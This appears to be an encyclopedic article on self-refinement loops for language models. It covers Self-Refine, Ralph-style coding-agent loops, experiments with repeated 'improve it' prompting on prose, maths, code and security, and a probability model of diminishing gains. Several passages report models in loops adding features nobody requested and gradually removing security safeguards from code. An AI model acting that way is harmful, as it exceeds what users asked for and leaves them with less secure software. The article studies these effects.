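# Self-refinement loops: how far repeated prompting can sustain AI work

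## What is a self-refinement loop?

A self-refinement loop is a procedure that repeatedly gives a language model its own earlier output and asks for a better version. Each revision is called a round. Typing "make this better" into a chatbot twice in a row is a way to run the loop by hand. The procedure works on anything a model can write, from a paragraph to a program of many thousand lines, and requires no further training.

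A language model (from here on, a model) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. The prompt is the text that a person or another program sends it. The context is everything the model can use when it produces its next output, including the prompt, earlier exchanges in the same session, and any files or test results that software has added. Contexts have a maximum length. Apart from the context, the output depends only on the model's parameters, which are numbers fixed by training, so a model started afresh has no record of earlier work unless a file or message puts it back in the context. An agent is a model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or search the web, and the results enter its context. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow. Claude Code, from the AI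 company Anthropic, and Codex, from its competitor OpenAI, are scaffolds for programming.

Self-refinement does not change the model's parameters. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) separates "inference refinement", which improves outputs while the model is in use, from "model optimization", which changes the model. Both are called self-improvement, and they are easy to confuse. Fifty rounds of refinement may improve an essay, but the next request, in a new session, goes to exactly the same model as before.

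### The procedure

Write M for the model, x for the task, yₜ for the version that exists after t rounds and fₜ for the feedback on that version. The loop then has three steps and a stopping rule:

- First output: y₀ = M(x)
- Feedback: fₜ = M(x, yₜ)
- Revision: yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

Each step also carries its own instruction, which the notation leaves out. In pseudocode:

```
version = model(task)
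history = []
repeat at most N times:
    feedback = model(task, version, "say what should change")
    if stopping_rule(feedback): stop
    add version and feedback to history
    version = model(task, history, "write a better version")
return version
```

This is a slightly simplified version of the algorithm published in *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which most later work starts from. A single model writes, critiques and revises. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds or on a signal in the feedback, such as a score that the critic has to give. The revision step sees all previous versions and feedback, which the designers intended to prevent repeated mistakes, so the context grows with every round. The basic algorithm returns the last version, even if an earlier one was better.

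The prompts contained worked examples of the feedback wanted, which had to be specific (pointing to a phrase or line) and actionable (naming a change). For a slow program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop, good feedback identifies the loop as the problem and proposes the formula n(n+1)/2. The examples therefore provided some human guidance, though nobody corrected the individual outputs.

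### What the original experiments found

Madaan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks using OpenAI's GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They allowed at most four rounds and compared the results with the same model answering once. These models date from 2022 and 2023 and are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

| Task | What the score counts | GPT-4, one answer | GPT-4, with the loop | Gain across the three models |
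|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue response | Preferred reply | 25.4 | 74.6 | 19.8 to 49.2 |
| Sentiment reversal (rewriting a review to reverse its verdict) | Preferred text | 3.8 | 36.2 | 21.6 to 32.4 |
| Constrained generation (a sentence using 20 to 30 given concepts) | Concepts covered | 15.0 | 45.0 | 9.0 to 30.0 |
| Code readability | Suitably named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 | 13.9 to 35.4 |
| Acronym generation | Preferred acronym | 30.4 | 56.0 | 10.0 to 25.6 |
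| Code optimization | Programs made faster | 27.3 | 36.0 | 3.6 to 8.7 |
| Mathematical reasoning | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 | 0 to 0.2 |

The paper loosely summarizes its gains as 5 to 40 percentage points, but the figures run from 0 to 49.2. The largest gain is in the dialogue task, where the two scores add up to 100 for every model because they are the two sides' shares of one head-to-head comparison. A lead of 49 points therefore means that the judge preferred the revised reply about three times in four. The judge was GPT-4, whose preferences on this task had a reported correlation of 71% with those of people.

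Mathematics gained least, by a wide margin, and code optimization gained second least. Madaan and colleagues attribute the result in mathematics to the critic's failure to find errors. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the problems was that everything looked good. When an external source told the model whether its current answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points. The loop did best on tasks where many outputs are acceptable and readers judge them by taste, or where a first attempt leaves visible gaps, such as a missing concept. It did worst where a single error that is hard to spot makes the answer wrong. Later researchers often failed to reproduce any gains from self-correction in reasoning.

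Scores rose with more rounds, but the gains shrank. Averaged over the three models, code optimization rose from 22.0 to 27.0, 27.9 and 28.8 over three rounds, and constrained generation rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7. Acronyms sometimes got worse from one round to the next because a change that improved one quality hurt another. For such tasks, the method had the model score several qualities separately to choose among versions.

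### Three kinds of loop

People use the word "loop" for procedures that differ a good deal in what reaches the model between one version and the next.

A bare loop repeats only a general instruction, such as "improve it", and adds no new information. A critique-and-revise loop has the model write feedback and then revise according to it; Self-Refine is the standard example. The feedback adds new text to the context, but it comes from the same model, so it leaves out anything that model fails to detect. An agent loop restarts or re-prompts a tool-using model on the same goal and keeps progress in files.

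Madaan and colleagues measured how much the written critique contributes by making it generic or removing it. On code optimization, ChatGPT scored 27.5 with specific feedback, 26.0 with a generic remark such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and 24.8 with no feedback, against 23.9 for a single answer. The generic and no-feedback conditions are close to a bare loop, and they produced somewhat over half and a quarter, respectively, of a small gain. On sentiment reversal, the score fell from 43.2 with specific feedback to 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none. On acronyms, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6 with a single answer, 48.0 with iteration but no feedback, and 56.4 with the full method. The size of the difference evidently depends on the task, but the bare version scored lower than the full method on all three.

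The agent loop works differently. In *Self-Improving Coding Agents*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) describes the usual cycle: the agent picks an unfinished item from a to-do list, implements it, runs the tests, commits the change if they pass, updates the list and its notes, and starts again with an empty context. Most rounds add the next piece of work rather than revise the previous one. Each round also gives the model new information: the next requirement and the test results. An agent loop that produces a working application overnight is therefore not evidence that fifty rounds of "improve it" would improve an essay.

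An outside check is a signal of quality that the revising model does not produce itself, such as a test, a proof checker, a measurement of running speed or a person's verdict. Any of the three loops can include one. The external hint about wrong answers in the mathematics experiment was an outside check. An agent loop can also run without one, if the agent alone decides when an item is finished.

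### Two other ways to spend the same effort

Another way to get more out of a fixed model is to draw many independent answers to the same prompt and choose among them. If each answer is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent answers is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.3 and k = 9, this is about 96%. The hard part is then recognising the right answer, by a vote, a test or a judge. Unlike independent answers, attempts in a loop can build on earlier ones, but a bad first attempt can also mislead the later ones.

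A loop with four rounds of critique and revision calls the model nine times, once for the first output and twice in each round. A fair comparison therefore sets the loop against nine independent answers rather than one. Even then, the loop uses more compute, because its prompts grow longer as the history accumulates.

The other alternative is one long stretch of reasoning. Developers now train models to try an approach, check it and go back, all within a single output before they answer. This resembles a self-refinement loop inside the model, but the model's training governs when it reconsiders and when it stops, and it need not produce a finished version until the end. In a loop, the scaffold controls the process by giving the model a complete version and prompting it for another, even if the existing one is already good. Results from 2023 come from models without this kind of training,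 which is a further reason not to apply them to current models.

### From better answers to longer work

Self-Refine was about improving a single answer. The step to sustained work came from programmers, and in a very crude form. In Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, the whole technique is one line for the command shell:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The line sends the contents of a file to a coding agent, waits for the agent to finish, and repeats this forever. Geoffrey Huntley, a software developer, named the method Ralph, after the hapless boy in *The Simpsons*. *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026), a memoir by a developer who had seen Huntley demonstrate the method a month before the post, dates the post to July 2025. Each run begins with an empty context, and the agent reads the plan and the code from disk. Huntley prompts the agent to do only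 the most important task in each run and to test it. He calls the tests "backpressure", meaning anything that rejects bad code before the next run builds on it.

Huntley used the loop to build a new programming language, CURSED, and claims that the technique could replace most outsourced programming on new projects. In the same post, he says that he would not use it on an existing codebase, expects it to get a new project about 90% done, and considers a senior engineer's guidance essential. He watched the agent's output for bad habits and rewrote the prompt to correct them, threw away the to-do list many times, and sometimes woke up to code that did not compile. Dex adds that a loop left running too long starts adding features nobody asked for, such as post-quantum cryptography. These accounts come from enthusiasts, have no comparison group, and describe a person and a loop working together.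 In a follow-up post from January 2026, *everything is a ralph loop*, Huntley even counts prompting by hand, with a pause between tasks, as the same technique.

Dex dates the release of Anthropic's plugin for Claude Code to December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* page, the plugin intercepts the agent when it tries to end its session and gives it the same prompt again, until the agent prints an agreed phrase or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Dex was disappointed, arguing that the point had always been to split the work into small pieces, each with its own context, rather than to run forever.

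Coding tools then added goal commands, which let the user state a condition, such as all tests passing, and keep the agent working until it holds. OpenAI added one to Codex on 30 April 2026. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, the programmer Willison (2026) described it as the company's version of the Ralph loop. On 21 May, OpenAI declared the feature no longer experimental and advertised work lasting "hours or days" (gihyo.jp, 2026). Claude Code gained a command of the same name in the week of 11 May, according to Anthropic's release notes.

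Codex and Claude Code differ in how they decide that a goal is complete. Codex must first compare the goal with concrete evidence, such as test output. In Claude Code, a second, smaller model decides after each turn, but according to Anthropic's documentation it runs no commands and opens no files. It reads only what the working agent has put into the conversation, so the user still has to name a test whose result will appear there. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* advises against a bare loop with the goal "Make this better" because it supplies no reliable completion condition.

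By June 2026 the practice had a name. On 7 June the developer Peter Steinberger posted that people should stop prompting coding agents and that "You should be designing loops that prompt your agents", as quoted in Software Mansion's *Designing Loops*. *Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026), published the same day, quotes a similar remark by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, and defines the activity as replacing yourself as the person who prompts the agent. Osmani was intrigued but sceptical, warned about cost, and insisted that an unattended loop also makes its mistakes unattended. *Practical Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026), published in August, requires the agent in a loop to test its results in every cycle, a definition that excludes the bare loop.

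### The hope at issue

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take, regardless of how long the model runs. A model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

Much of the enthusiasm rests on the hope that a loop can extend this figure without a new model. If each round improves the work a little, enough rounds might replace a more capable model, at the expense of time or money. That depends on how fast the gains shrink. Suppose the first round adds g points and every later round adds a fraction r of the gain before it. Endless rounds then add g/(1 − r) in total, which for r = ½ is only twice the first round's gain. In the 2023 constrained generation task, the successive gains were 11.3, 6.4 and 3.0 points. They roughly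 halved each time, and if that pattern had continued, all further rounds together would have added about three more points. For a loop to replace a more capable model, gains have to shrink much more slowly than that, or the loop needs some input that keeps renewing them.

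## What happens when a model is told to improve the same piece of work ten times?

In the Self-Refine experiments of 2023, a model revised its work for at most four rounds, using its own written critique. Other researchers have since run loops of five to fifteen rounds on scientific abstracts, research ideas, competition mathematics and code, giving the model little more than the latest version and the same instruction each round. The results depended heavily on the kind of work.

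### Prose

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning ten times each. In every round the model received the paper's title, the current abstract and the same instruction, but no earlier versions. They ran the experiment once at the default temperature and once at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At 0 the model picks the most likely next word, so identical input should give identical output.

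To measure how much a round changed, they used edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Dividing by length makes abstracts comparable:

Δₜ = edit distance between Vₜ and Vₜ₊₁ / length of the longer of the two

Here Vₜ is the version after t rounds. A Δ of 0.06 in an abstract of 1,200 characters means 72 edits. An abstract reaches an exact fixed point when a round returns it unchanged. It reaches an approximate fixed point when two rounds in a row each have a Δ below 0.02 and change the word count by less than 3%. Every abstract reached an approximate fixed point, including 15 comparison abstracts from 2020.

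| | 2025 abstracts, default temperature | 2025 abstracts, temperature 0 | 2020 abstracts, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rounds to approximate fixed point | 2.42 | 1.38 | 1.67 |
| Mean rounds to exact fixed point | 4.66 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| Abstracts that reached an exact fixed point | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Abstracts unchanged in the last round | 56% | 92% | 80% |

At temperature 0, the text stopped changing after 2.6 rounds on average, but the last row shows that it sometimes started changing again. All 50 abstracts came back unchanged at some point, yet four changed again in the tenth round, so a little randomness remained even at temperature 0. At the default temperature, at least 38% of the abstracts came back unchanged once and then changed in a later round.

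For the default temperature, Wu and colleagues fitted a curve to the average change per round:

Δₜ ≈ A·exp(−kt) + c, with A = 0.0585, k = 0.923 and c = 0.0070

The first round of revision is t = 0. A is the part of the initial change that dies away, k sets how fast it does so, and c is the floor that the change approaches. Since exp(−0.923) is about 0.40, the change above the floor shrinks by about 60% each round. The curve gives a change of 6.6% in the first round, 3.0% in the second and 1.6% in the third, then flattens towards 0.7%, or roughly eight characters in 1,200. The fit is very close (R² = 0.990), but a curve with three adjustable parameters can easily fit ten smoothly falling averages, so this is weak evidence for this particular formula. The curve also describes the amount of editing, which does not necessarily reflect quality.

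Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from another company, judged the quality of the revisions. It compared the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten of the abstracts revised at temperature 0, and preferred the tenth every time. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average score for conciseness rose from 3.9 to 4.2 after one round and 5.0 after ten, while scientific style rose from 3.5 to 4.1 and 5.0. These scores are hard to reconcile with the edit distances, because most of the editing happened in the first round but most of the gain on both measures came from the next nine, which changed very little. The test used ten abstracts and one model as judge, with no human readers, and every final version got a perfect score. It is therefore better evidence that repeated revision did no visible harm than that it greatly improved the abstracts.

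Two features of the design also made GPT-5.5 more likely to stop making changes early. The instruction told it to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal and to avoid needless synonyms, so it explicitly allowed the model to stop, which a plain "improve it" does not. The researchers also switched off the model's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show what GPT-5.5 does when it can think before editing.

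An instruction that demands a change every time produces a different pattern. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of the open models Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, paraphrase sentences for 15 rounds. Although a sentence can be paraphrased in a vast number of ways, the models soon alternated between two groups of similar wordings. In one example, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster (a delaying tactic in the US Senate) a safeguard in round 7, a protection in round 8 and a safeguard again in round 9.

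Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing each version with the one from two rounds before. Their score is 1 minus the average edit distance between the two, so 1 means a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.81, and Llama 3 70B, whose cycle was weaker, scored 0.60. For comparison, a single direct paraphrase differs from its source by about 0.68, which would correspond to a score of 0.32. A text that never changes also scores 1, so distinguishing a cycle from no change requires comparing neighbouring versions. Those comparisons did show the alternation.

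The cycle persisted when the researchers chose randomly among four prompts, rotated among four models or raised the temperature. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round barely weakened it (0.77 to 0.73), while swapping words around weakened it more (to 0.62). When the prompt also included the previous version and required the new one to differ from both, the model settled into a cycle of three. Some of the regularity arose because the researchers generated ten candidates per round and kept the most probable; choosing among the ten at random weakened the cycle. Wang and colleagues found similar behaviour, with a score of 0.86, when the task was to polish a paragraph, which is close to an ordinary request for improvement.

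Meaning can drift as well as wording. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes how distortions build up when a model repeatedly translates a news article into another language and back. For example, the small model Llama 3.1 8B garbled an English article that it passed repeatedly through Thai. The instructions for revising the abstracts explicitly required preserving every claim and number, and the judge thought the revisions avoided such distortions.

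### Questions with a right answer

Smooth prose can hide a lack of progress, so arithmetic and mathematics are a harder test. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) ran 144 sequences of ten rounds on three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tasks were arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of the sequences, the model received only its last output and an instruction to improve or correct it without adding new information. The average edit distance per round fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds 6 and 7. Claude 3 Haiku's fell by 84% and Gemini's by 37%. On arithmetic and code, accuracy stayed level or declined slightly while the models kept rewording answers that remained wrong.

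In the other half, DeVilling inserted one outside check at round 3, such as a single calculation. The amount of change then rose by 28%, from 0.148 to 0.190. That figure measures how much the models rewrote and doesn't show whether more answers were right. DeVilling interprets the pattern as a structural limit on models that receive no outside evidence. Tests on three small models cannot establish that, and the ban on new information made some stagnation likely from the start. Individual sequences also followed the pattern less consistently than the averages did. Only nine of the 24 unchecked GPT-4o-mini sequences met the study's main criterion for a plateau.

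*Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) reports a more surprising result in mathematics. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on 50 problems each in mathematics, code and research ideas. Each problem ran for 12 turns, with a first answer followed by eleven revisions. Three of the instructions were vague ("improve it", "make it better", "refine it") and two were specific to the kind of work. In mathematics, the specific instructions were to elaborate on each step or to try an alternative method.

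Averaged over the five instructions, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% and Llama's from 6.9% to 40.5%, and most newly solved problems appeared between turns 8 and 12. Much of this gain came from the instruction to elaborate, under which Claude finished at 76%, Llama at 82% and GPT-OSS-20B at 74%. If the five instructions carry equal weight, Claude's average under the other four was about 37% at the end, a little above where it began. Llama also gained under vague instructions, ending at 34% with "improve it" and 44% with "make it better", but it stayed at or below 16% with "refine it".

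These are the largest late gains in any of the experiments, and they need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. The problems were rated above 7 out of 10 for difficulty on a benchmark of olympiad mathematics, and an 82% success rate is extraordinary for a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B. A Gemini model graded all twelve attempts at once, using the reference solution. It may have scored long, thorough explanations too generously, which comparing only the final answers would rule out. If the gains are real, the likely reason is that asking the model to elaborate makes it do more of the mathematics, whereas "refine it" leads it to tidy up what is already there.

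An unguarded loop can also lose a right answer, as one run shows. The problem amounts to linking the whole numbers from 1 to n whenever two of them add up to a perfect square, and finding the smallest n from which the links always connect all the numbers into one group. Told to "improve" its solution, Claude Sonnet 4 started with 15, found the correct answer, 14, at turn 3 and kept it through turn 6. At turn 7 it went back to 15 and defended that answer until the end, so a loop that returned its last version would have returned the wrong answer.

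### Code that loses its task

In code, Javaji and colleagues found that results got worse over the turns rather than improving late. The problems came from DS-1000, a collection of Python data-science tasks with tests that run the program. The stronger models did best on their first answer (Claude Sonnet 4 started at a 90% pass rate in the runs that asked for faster code), and their pass rates then fell, often to near zero by turn 4. Under vague instructions, the programs also grew, to more than 40 times their original number of lines for Claude and 34 times for GPT-OSS-20B.

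Some of this collapse may come from the experiment's design. From the second turn on, the model received only its last output and the instruction, so it no longer had the original task unless the output happened to repeat it. The tests still checked that task, so a revision could be a sensible program and still fail. A limit of 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per output may also have cut off some of the longest programs. Javaji and colleagues did not run a version in which the model kept the task, so their data don't show how much each cause contributed. The result may not apply when a person types "make it better" into a chatbot, because the original request normally stays in the conversation.

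Not every run collapsed. In one that Javaji and colleagues print in full, Llama 3.1 8B revised a plotting program in response to the repeated prompt "make it better", and the program passed the tests in ten of twelve turns, including the last. The two failures came from a reference to a function that did not exist and a text string missing its closing quotation marks. Restating the task would not obviously have prevented either error. A Gemini judge also scored how well the program's complexity suited its simple purpose, and that score fell from 7 out of 10 to 2 after one revision and later to 1. The tests did not measure this excess complexity, which would have made the code harder to maintain.

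A newer model did much better with equally little memory. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) gave 230 Java files of 50 to 200 lines, from a well-kept teaching collection, to GPT-5.1. For five rounds they repeated the prompt "Refactor this code for improved readability", at temperature 0 and with only the current file in the context. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. The model left 45% of lines unchanged in the first round, then 76%, 86%, 89% and 92%. Each round broke the function of only a few files.

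The model kept changing the files, though they were good to begin with. Over five rounds, the average file grew from 58 to 73 lines of code and from about three methods (named blocks of code) to about six, while comments inside the code nearly disappeared. The researchers also started with damaged copies, some with meaningless names and some without comments, and these ended up with about the same number of code lines and methods. GPT-5.1 evidently moves towards a preferred style from different starting points. Peitek and colleagues measured changes in the code but did not have anyone rate its readability, so it is unclear whether that style is easier to read.

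Their result makes it unlikely that missing history alone ruins code. The comparison is loose, because the model was newer and was told not to change the code's behaviour. But a complete Java file, like an abstract, contains most of what a revision has to preserve. Losing the task should do more damage when the code is a snippet that answers a question about someone's data, because the snippet leaves out most of that information.

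### "Write better code"

*Can LLMs write better code* (Willison, 2025) describes an informal experiment by Max Woolf, a data scientist. Woolf gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a small programming problem and answered each solution with "write better code", and the model could see the whole conversation each time. The task was to take a million random whole numbers between 1 and 100,000 and find the difference between the smallest and the largest whose digits add up to 30. The first program was correct and took 657 milliseconds. Woolf timed each version but did not show the model the timings. He also repeated the experiment with detailed instructions, in which he defined "fully optimized" code, told the model to plan its optimizations first and threatened it with a $100 fine.

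| Version | Speed-up with "write better code" | Speed-up with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1× | 59× |
| Round 1 | 2.7× | 9.1× |
| Round 2 | 5.1× | 65× |
| Round 3 | 4.1× | 100× |
| Round 4 | about 100× | 95× |

With the vague instruction, the early rounds improved the program, for example by calculating all the digit sums in advance. The program from round 2 crashed until Woolf repaired it. Round 3 was a step back and looked like the start of a plateau. Then round 4 introduced Numba, a tool that compiles Python into fast machine code, and the running time dropped to about 6 milliseconds. Stopping the loop at the first disappointing round would have missed nearly all of the gain. Round 4 also added features nobody had requested, including a system for logging performance data and a decorated results table.

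With the detailed instructions, the model used Numba in its first answer, so one detailed request achieved more than the vague one did in three rounds, and with far less code. The later rounds added less than they appear to in the table. In round 1 the model replaced the digit sum with a trick that works for hexadecimal numbers but not for decimal ones, and the error stayed in the program until Woolf pointed it out before round 4. The programs timed in rounds 1 to 3 therefore computed the wrong thing, and two of them also needed repairs before they would run. Among correct programs, the loop improved the speed-up from 59× to 95×.

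According to Willison, such a bare request works because the model treats every prompt as a new problem. "Write better code" therefore amounts to showing it some code and asking for improvements, and it makes little difference who wrote the code. This explains why a second look can find improvements, but a test of one problem with one run per condition can't show how often it does.

### Security

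Quality declines most clearly in security, which a program's ordinary tests seldom cover. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs that tools and experts had found free of vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under four kinds of instruction: make it faster, add features, make it more secure, or simply improve it. Across all four, the programs averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the early rounds, 4.7 in the middle rounds and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10.

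Requests for new features, which are not a bare loop, raised the average. But the plain instruction to improve the code also led to 67 distinct vulnerabilities across the ten programs. In one of them, a function for querying a database, GPT-4o simplified the queries in round 2, which removed the safeguard that keeps a user's input separate from the command. By round 4 it was pasting input directly into queries, and by round 10 an attacker could exploit the function in several ways. Each version looked more sophisticated than the one before. Increases in complexity and in vulnerabilities were correlated (0.64), which fits the growth in the other coding experiments.

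*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports the same tendency in 96 chains of revisions, also by GPT-4o. Security declined in 28.6% of cases even when the prompt told the model to harden the code. The paper suggests that the model trades off several aims in each revision and gradually neglects a requirement stated only in the prompt, for example by deleting a validation step. Both studies used a model from 2024, so their results don't show how often a current model would weaken security in this way.

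### What a more specific instruction changes

A specific instruction moves the work in the direction requested, but often makes it worse in some way the instruction doesn't mention. An experiment by Javaji and colleagues includes an extreme case. Given the keyword "ocean currents", Claude Sonnet 4 first proposed swarms of tiny sensors that harvest energy and map the currents. It then received the instruction "Make this idea more novel and surprising" eleven times. By turn 2 the sensors had become engineered plankton, by turn 3 quantum-entangled organisms that sense the future, and by turn 12 the ocean was the universe's unfinished autobiography. A Gemini judge's score for originality rose from 6 to 9, and its score for feasibility fell from 5 to 1. When the instruction asked for practical ideas instead, Claude's ideas reached nearly perfect scores for feasibility and clarity by turn 8.

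The small Llama model failed differently, mostly repeating itself even when asked for novelty. By turn 12, fewer than a tenth of its short phrases were new, although the text had grown to more than 16 times its original length.

In code, specific instructions limited growth in length but did not preserve correctness. After twelve turns, Claude's programs were 24 times their original length under "improve it" and 44 times under "make it better" or "refine it", compared with 14 times when the prompt asked for speed and 10 times when it asked for readability. Yet the collapse from a 90% pass rate happened under the request for speed. The gap between the vague instructions shows that small differences in wording can matter too. The paper's own wording is inconsistent, describing the model's work as something that "can be better" in the main text and as "good" in the appendix.

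The security experiment shows the same trade-off. GPT-4o introduced 38 vulnerabilities when told to improve security, 67 when told only to improve the code, and 124 when told to make it faster. Asking specifically for speed therefore did more harm than asking for improvement in general. Even the request for security brought a net improvement in only 27% of rounds, mostly among the first three. Later rounds often cancelled these gains by adding subtler flaws, such as home-made cryptography in place of a standard library. In the experiment with GPT-5.1 and the Java files, asking the model to focus on naming changed little overall, and it sometimes renamed things back and forth.

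### Three outcomes

After ten rounds, a text may have stopped changing, may still be changing without getting better, or may have become worse. The first is easy to detect. Wu and colleagues suggest ending the loop once the edit distance stays small for several rounds, which would have saved most of their ten rounds on each abstract. But a small edit distance shows only that the model has nothing more to change. In the problem about perfect squares, Claude gave the same wrong answer for the last six turns.

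Change without improvement is harder to spot. When a model alternates between two versions, each differs from the one before, so comparing only consecutive versions suggests that the work is still changing. Comparing each version with all earlier ones, as Peitek and colleagues did, reveals the repetition. Neither comparison detects decline, which requires a test of the specific quality that may have been lost. For example, a revised program may be longer, better organized and nearly identical to the previous version, but lack a security check that version had.

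The evidence for the three outcomes also comes from models of different ages. The newest models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.1, settled quickly and did little visible damage. The collapses and security failures occurred with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and other older or smaller models. Better models may well have made the bare loop safer, but the newer experiments also used gentler instructions and easier material, and neither experiment tested the model on a hard question with a right answer. The newer results do not show that ten rounds now produce steady improvement.

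Even when the tenth version is better than the first, the loop may have been a poor use of effort. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of ways to improve generated code, notes that studies of code quality compare the last round with the first output without giving the alternative the same budget. The review found no study that compared explicit refinement with a reasoning model's internal revision at equal length. Independent attempts can do better than a loop. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B on reasoning problems gradually fell over repeated refinement, while a majority vote among separate answers from the same model kept improving.

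## Why do gains shrink after a few rounds?

When a task has a right answer, a round of revision can change the score only by fixing wrong answers or breaking right ones. As accuracy rises, there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break, so the gains shrink even if the model revises just as well in the tenth round as in the first.

### A model with two probabilities

Let a(t) be the share of answers that are right after t rounds. Let c be the chance that a right answer survives a round, and k the chance that a round fixes a wrong one. The right answers after the next round are the old right ones that survived plus the wrong ones that the round fixed:

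a(t+1) = c·a(t) + k·(1 − a(t))

Accuracy stops moving when a(t+1) equals a(t). Solving for that value gives the limit:

a\* = k / (1 − c + k)

Subtracting a\* from both sides of the first equation gives a(t+1) − a\* = (c − k)·(a(t) − a\*), and therefore:

a(t) = a\* + (c − k)ᵗ·(a(0) − a\*)

Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by c − k. Each gain is also c − k times the one before it, so c − k is the ratio r from the earlier calculation of what endless rounds can add. The starting accuracy affects the initial distance to the limit, but not the limit itself.

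The table starts from 60% accuracy and keeps k at 0.10, so the model fixes one wrong answer in ten per round.

| Rounds | c = 0.95 | c = 0.85 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 61.0% | 55.0% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 62.6% | 48.4% | 70.8% |
| 5 | 63.7% | 44.7% | 76.4% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 41.1% | 86.1% |
| Limit | 66.7% | 40.0% | 100% |

With c = 0.95, the model is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to break a right one, yet endless revision adds less than 7 points to the score. Once the score levels off, each round fixes about 3.3 answers in every 100 and breaks about as many. If c is 0.85 and the model is just as able to fix errors, the score falls steadily towards 40%.

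With c = 1, a perfect outside check rejects every revision that would break a right answer, so accuracy keeps rising. The formula becomes 1 − 0.4·0.9ᵗ, the same form as the formula for drawing independent answers until one is right. With such a check, revising beats starting over only if the model is more likely to succeed when it sees the old attempt than when it doesn't.

A round improves the score if k/(1 − c), the chance of fixing a wrong answer divided by the chance of breaking a right one, is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's current accuracy. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that this requirement rises steeply with accuracy. At 75% accuracy, the chance of fixing a wrong answer has to be more than 3 times the chance of breaking a right one, and at 95% more than 19 times. An accurate model can therefore fix a good share of its errors, rarely break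 right answers and still end up with a lower score. In a test reported by Zhang (2026) in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Phi-4-reasoning-plus revised its answers to 1,319 grade-school maths problems. It fixed 27 of 99 wrong answers (27%) and broke 31 of 1,220 right ones (2.5%), for a net loss of four. A length limit cut off the reasoning on about half of the first answers, so the figures may not describe how the model revises when it can finish thinking.

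### How well the model fits

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same equation and tested it with eight models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 Turbo, on eight benchmarks, though not every model on every benchmark. For five rounds they asked the same question again and showed the model only its latest answer. They estimated the starting accuracy, c and k from the first round alone and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to all the rounds afterwards. The predicted curves in their graphs run close to the measured ones, but the paper gives no overall figure for the error.

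They also artificially set the starting accuracy to values between 0% and 100%, and Llama 3 8B ended at the same accuracy each time, as the equation predicts. When the prompt was "Are you sure?", its accuracy on grade-school maths fell towards a lower limit because the wording made the model too ready to abandon right answers.

The experiment suits the equation because the model saw only the question and its latest answer. If the answer is a single label, such as yes or no, this setup almost guarantees that the chance of switching is the same in every round. In a loop that keeps its whole history in the context, that chance may change, because earlier mistakes can affect the next attempt.

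### Where the model breaks down

The equation uses the same probabilities for every question. Suppose instead that 40 of 100 answers are wrong, and that in each round the model has a 20% chance of fixing each of 20 wrong answers and no chance of fixing the other 20. The average k is still 0.10, and a perfect check still protects the right answers. Accuracy after one round is 64%, as before. But it then reaches 73.4% after five rounds and 77.9% after ten, compared with 76.4% and 86.1% under the equation, and it can never pass 80% because 20 answers always stay wrong.

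In general, if kᵢ is the chance of fixing question i and n is the number of questions, accuracy with a perfect check is

a(t) = 1 − (1/n)·Σ(1 − kᵢ)ᵗ

where the sum runs over the questions that the model got wrong at first. Any question with kᵢ = 0 contributes the same loss forever, and one with kᵢ = 0.001 does so for all practical purposes. The average k also falls as the loop proceeds, because the easy errors leave the pool first. In the example it drops from 0.10 to 0.05 after five rounds and 0.02 after ten, although the model's ability on each question has not changed.

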